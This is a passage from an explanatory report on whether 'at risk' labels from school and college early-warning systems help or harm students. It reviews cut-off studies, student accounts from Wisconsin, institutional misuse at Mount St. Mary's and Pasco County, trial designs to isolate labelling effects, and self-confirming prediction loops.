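The result for Needs Improvement is the most relevant to early warnings, though it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Only 38% of students near that cut-off went to college, so 2.1 points is a noticeable difference. The label had the largest effect on students who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. Among tenth-graders in this group, the Advanced label raised college enrolment from about 39% to 49%.

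A gap at a cut-off could mean that the better label encouraged students or that the worse one discouraged them. Papay and colleagues used students' earlier results to find out which. Among students who had already received a Warning, getting another one instead of Needs Improvement made no difference. The label affected students who had done better before, which suggests that it discouraged them. If risk labels work the same way, a flag would have little effect on students who have been failing for years and more on those who had thought they were doing well. Many false alarms probably involve students in the second group.

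The study can't separate students' reactions from those of their teachers and parents. Papay and colleagues think students' own reactions explain at least part of the effect, because the effect was concentrated among students without college plans, and teachers would rarely know about students' plans. Teachers may know about them more often than the researchers assume, particularly in small schools.

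Studies elsewhere disagree about whether a worse label does harm. *Might progress assessments hinder equitable progress?* found some evidence from England that pupils who narrowly got the higher grade in an eighth-grade English assessment did better in national exams two years later. The evidence was much stronger for poorer pupils. *The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes* (Brownstein, 2023) used data on about 717,000 eleventh-graders in Michigan and found no evidence of a large effect on college enrolment or degrees. The Michigan students were older than those in Massachusetts, and many had probably already decided about college.

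### When a bad label helps

*The impact of standardized test feedback in math* (Beuchert, Eriksen and Krægpøth, 2020) compared Danish third-graders on either side of the cut-offs between test grades. Brownstein reports that receiving the lower grade raised sixth-grade mathematics scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with the largest effect at the lowest cut-off. Parents saw only the grade label and not the score behind it, so they may have learned something new from a bad grade and helped their children as a result.

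A harsher Danish label had wider benefits. From the mid-2010s until 2024–25, schools told eighth-graders halfway through the year whether they were ready for upper secondary education. Aarhus University's *Wake-up call in Year 8 leads to higher grades and more education* describes a study by Søren Albeck Nielsen and Thorbjørn Sejr Guul, who compared pupils with average marks just below and just above the required 4, on a scale from −3 to 12. Pupils just below 4, whom schools declared "not ready", got better final exam results the next year than those just above. They were also more likely to complete upper secondary school and to enter higher education within five years.

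The "not ready" pupils reported concentrating more in class and cut back on part-time jobs. Teachers gave them no more support than they gave other pupils, and extra help from schools or parents did not explain the improvement. The label did no measurable harm to their well-being, and they reported feeling safer and less lonely than pupils who had just passed.

This is the best evidence that a negative label can help even without extra support. But the Danish pupils had a clear target and a second assessment a year later. Nielsen attributes the benefit to the early signal and the real second chance, and notes that international research has found harm where a bad assessment meant repeating a year or losing a place. A flag that predicts a ninth-grader won't graduate in four years doesn't give the student a target or a date for trying again. The study also leaves out pupils whom schools declared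 "not ready" for personal or social reasons, who may have reacted worse to the label.

### How students take a warning

Evidence on how warnings from early-warning systems affect students is mostly anecdotal. Young (2018), in *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove*, recounts a story from Mark Milliron, a cofounder of the software company Civitas Learning. A working mother fell behind when her two children had flu and a large project came up at work. As she was about to catch up, an automatic email told her that she had missed three classes and that the college would drop her if she missed another. She took it as a sign from God that she should not be in school, and left.

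The email stated an attendance rule and a penalty. A college could have sent it without predicting anything, so the story is more about a badly written message than a risk label. Milliron also said that early-warning messages had an "almost double-digit negative impact" at some colleges his company had studied. Young does not say which outcome Milliron meant or give any data, and Milliron's company sells such technology, so it has an interest in convincing colleges that the details matter. Still, the claim is compatible with the trial at four American colleges, where students who got warning emails withdrew from their courses more often.

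Comparisons with classmates carry a similar risk. Stephanie Teasley, who has studied student dashboards, worries that a woman on an engineering course who sees that she is below average may conclude that she doesn't belong. Teasley suggests comparing students with others who started with the same preparation. Milliron recommends also writing to students when they do well, and says that "we're proud of you" is one of the best subject lines for getting their attention. New America's *How You Say It Matters* gives colleges guidance on wording messages based on predictions.

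Researchers have also raised concerns about students flagged by mistake. Bird and colleagues warn in Education Next (2021) that being labelled "at risk" could deepen doubts that students from underrepresented groups already have about college. McConvey and colleagues cite the term "algorithmic stigmatization" for the stress and stigma that wrong predictions can cause. Both harms are plausible, but neither paper measured them.

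### What Wisconsin students said

Many Wisconsin students did not know that DEWS existed, so they could hardly react to their label. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at Cudahy High School near Milwaukee, first heard of the system from the reporter Todd Feathers. Townsend told The Markup that the state should use such predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Newton said that the words "high risk" do not motivate students who are already struggling. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably seen her as high-risk, told The Markup that "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them".

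The articles don't report the three students' own scores. The students' accounts show how the label sounds to the people it describes, and a school that wants to tell students their scores should take those accounts seriously. The accounts can't show that DEWS lowered anyone's results. While the scores stayed secret, the label could affect students only through the adults who saw it.

Townsend also described how an adult's expectations can affect a student without any algorithm. Her counsellor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which teach college-level material in high school, because her marks had gone up and down in her junior year. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she took AP literature and AP psychology, which she said she enjoyed. A red label on the counsellor's screen might have made the advice even more cautious, or it might have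 made no difference.

### When institutions use the label for something else

In autumn 2015, Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland gave its new students a survey, which its introduction called a "valuable tool" that would help them learn about themselves (Student Press Law Center, 2016). The university's president, Simon Newman, intended to use it to find 20 to 25 first-year students to dismiss. Students who left before 25 September would not count in the university's retention rate, because it had to report its enrolment to the federal government as of that date, according to *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, a student newspaper story republished by FIRE.

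"This one thing will boost our retention 4-5 percent," Newman wrote in an email quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Controversy over fired professors at Mount St. Mary's goes national*. In an invented example, 90 of 450 new students would leave within a year, so retention would be 80%. If 22 of those 90 leave before the count, the rate rises to 360 out of 428, or 84%, even though the number of students who stay is the same. If the survey is wrong about half of the 22, the rate still rises to about 82%, but the university has pushed out 11 students who would have stayed.

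The plan would have offered these students a refund, according to WBEZ's *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*. When faculty members objected, Newman told one of them to stop thinking of students as "cuddly bunnies" and said, "You just have to drown the bunnies". After the newspaper published the story in January 2016, Newman fired its faculty adviser and a tenured professor and demoted the provost, who had openly criticised the plan. He acknowledged the remark but said the story had misrepresented a plan meant to help students. He later resigned.

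The Tampa Bay Times reported in November 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of about 420 schoolchildren it thought might become criminals. The office combined its own records with child-welfare files and the school district's data on grades, attendance and discipline. Getting a D or an F, or having suffered abuse, could count against a pupil. Parents did not know about the list. The sheriff's office said it used the list to offer mentoring and support. In 2021 the district restricted the data it shared.

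Both cases show that a list of struggling students can be useful to people whose aims differ from those of the staff who made it, but neither shows how the label affected the students' results. Using the list for a new purpose also changes how much harm a mistake does. A school can accept seven false alarms in ten if a flag leads to a phone call home, but the same error rate is very hard to defend if a flag puts a child on a police list.

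### Separating the label from the help

Trials of whole programmes can't show whether the label does harm, because they compare students who got both a flag and help with students who got neither:

measured effect = effect of the help + effect of the label.

Suppose a school flags 100 students for tutoring, 30 of whom would otherwise fail. The tutoring keeps 5 of those 30 from failing, but the label discourages 5 of the other 70, who then fail. A trial would show no net effect on the number of failures, and the school may conclude that the tutoring was useless when it only needed to offer the tutoring more tactfully.

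Comparisons at a cut-off also can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of the help that follows it, as Papay and colleagues warn. The uncertain estimate that a red DEWS label raised graduation by about 5 points includes any effect the label itself had on staff, as well as any help they gave. Similarly, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes a trial at Georgia State University that tested proactive advising and algorithmic alerts as a single package.

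*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) argues that systems should measure whether being flagged helps or harms students. To do so, researchers would have to give students the same help and vary only the label. One design adapts the method that Lee and colleagues used in admissions:

1. Train two models of similar accuracy to score the same students.
2. Have a central team offer the same help to every student whom either model flags, without telling teachers who is getting it.
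3. For each student whom only one model flags, choose at random which model's result the teacher sees.
4. Compare the students' later results, including some work marked by people who can't see the flags.

No student would lose help, and no teacher would see a score from a model known to be worse. The models should also disagree about enough students. Bird and colleagues report that only 60% of the college students one model rated high-risk were also rated high-risk by another. If each model flags 200 of 1,000 students, both will flag 120 students and only one will flag another 160. Detecting a labelling effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,200 students flagged by only one model, or about 20,000 students in all. A large university system or a state could run a study of that size.

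In a trial that randomises students, a teacher who sees some of them flagged may take time away from the others, which would distort the comparison. Researchers could avoid this by randomising teachers or whole schools, but they would need many more students. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that trials in education tend to randomise students or classes even when the programme is meant to change staff decisions.

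Testing the effect on students themselves would be simpler. A university could offer the same tutoring to all flagged students, tell a random half that a model had identified them as at risk, and tell the rest only that tutoring was available.

### How a harmful label confirms itself

If a label raises a student's risk of failing, the extra failures end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. Computer scientists call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". Suppose a school flags every student with a risk of at least 30%, and students who have changed schools twice have a 28% risk if they are not flagged and a 33% risk if they are, because teachers give up sooner on flagged students.

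| | First model's estimate | Flagged? | Share who fail | Next model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate slightly too high | 31% | Yes | 33% | 33% |
| Estimate slightly too low | 27% | No | 28% | 28% |

A small error in the first model determines which row the school ends up in, and the school then stays there. In both rows the next model is perfectly calibrated, so an ordinary audit would find nothing wrong. If the label harms one group of students more than another, it will also widen the gap between the groups in the records, and the next model's predictions will reflect the wider gap as if it came from the students themselves.

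Effective help distorts the data in the opposite direction. If help lowers the failure rate by five points and the label raises it by five, the flag will appear to have had no effect.

The records Wisconsin used to train its later models probably already contained such effects, if there were any, because DEWS had probably scored most of the students in them. A developer can look for the problem by recording who was flagged and when. Those records alone won't show whether the flag itself had an effect, because flagged students were at higher risk to begin with. The school would also have to leave a few randomly chosen students near the cut-off unflagged each year, while still offering them help, and check whether they fail less often than similar flagged students.
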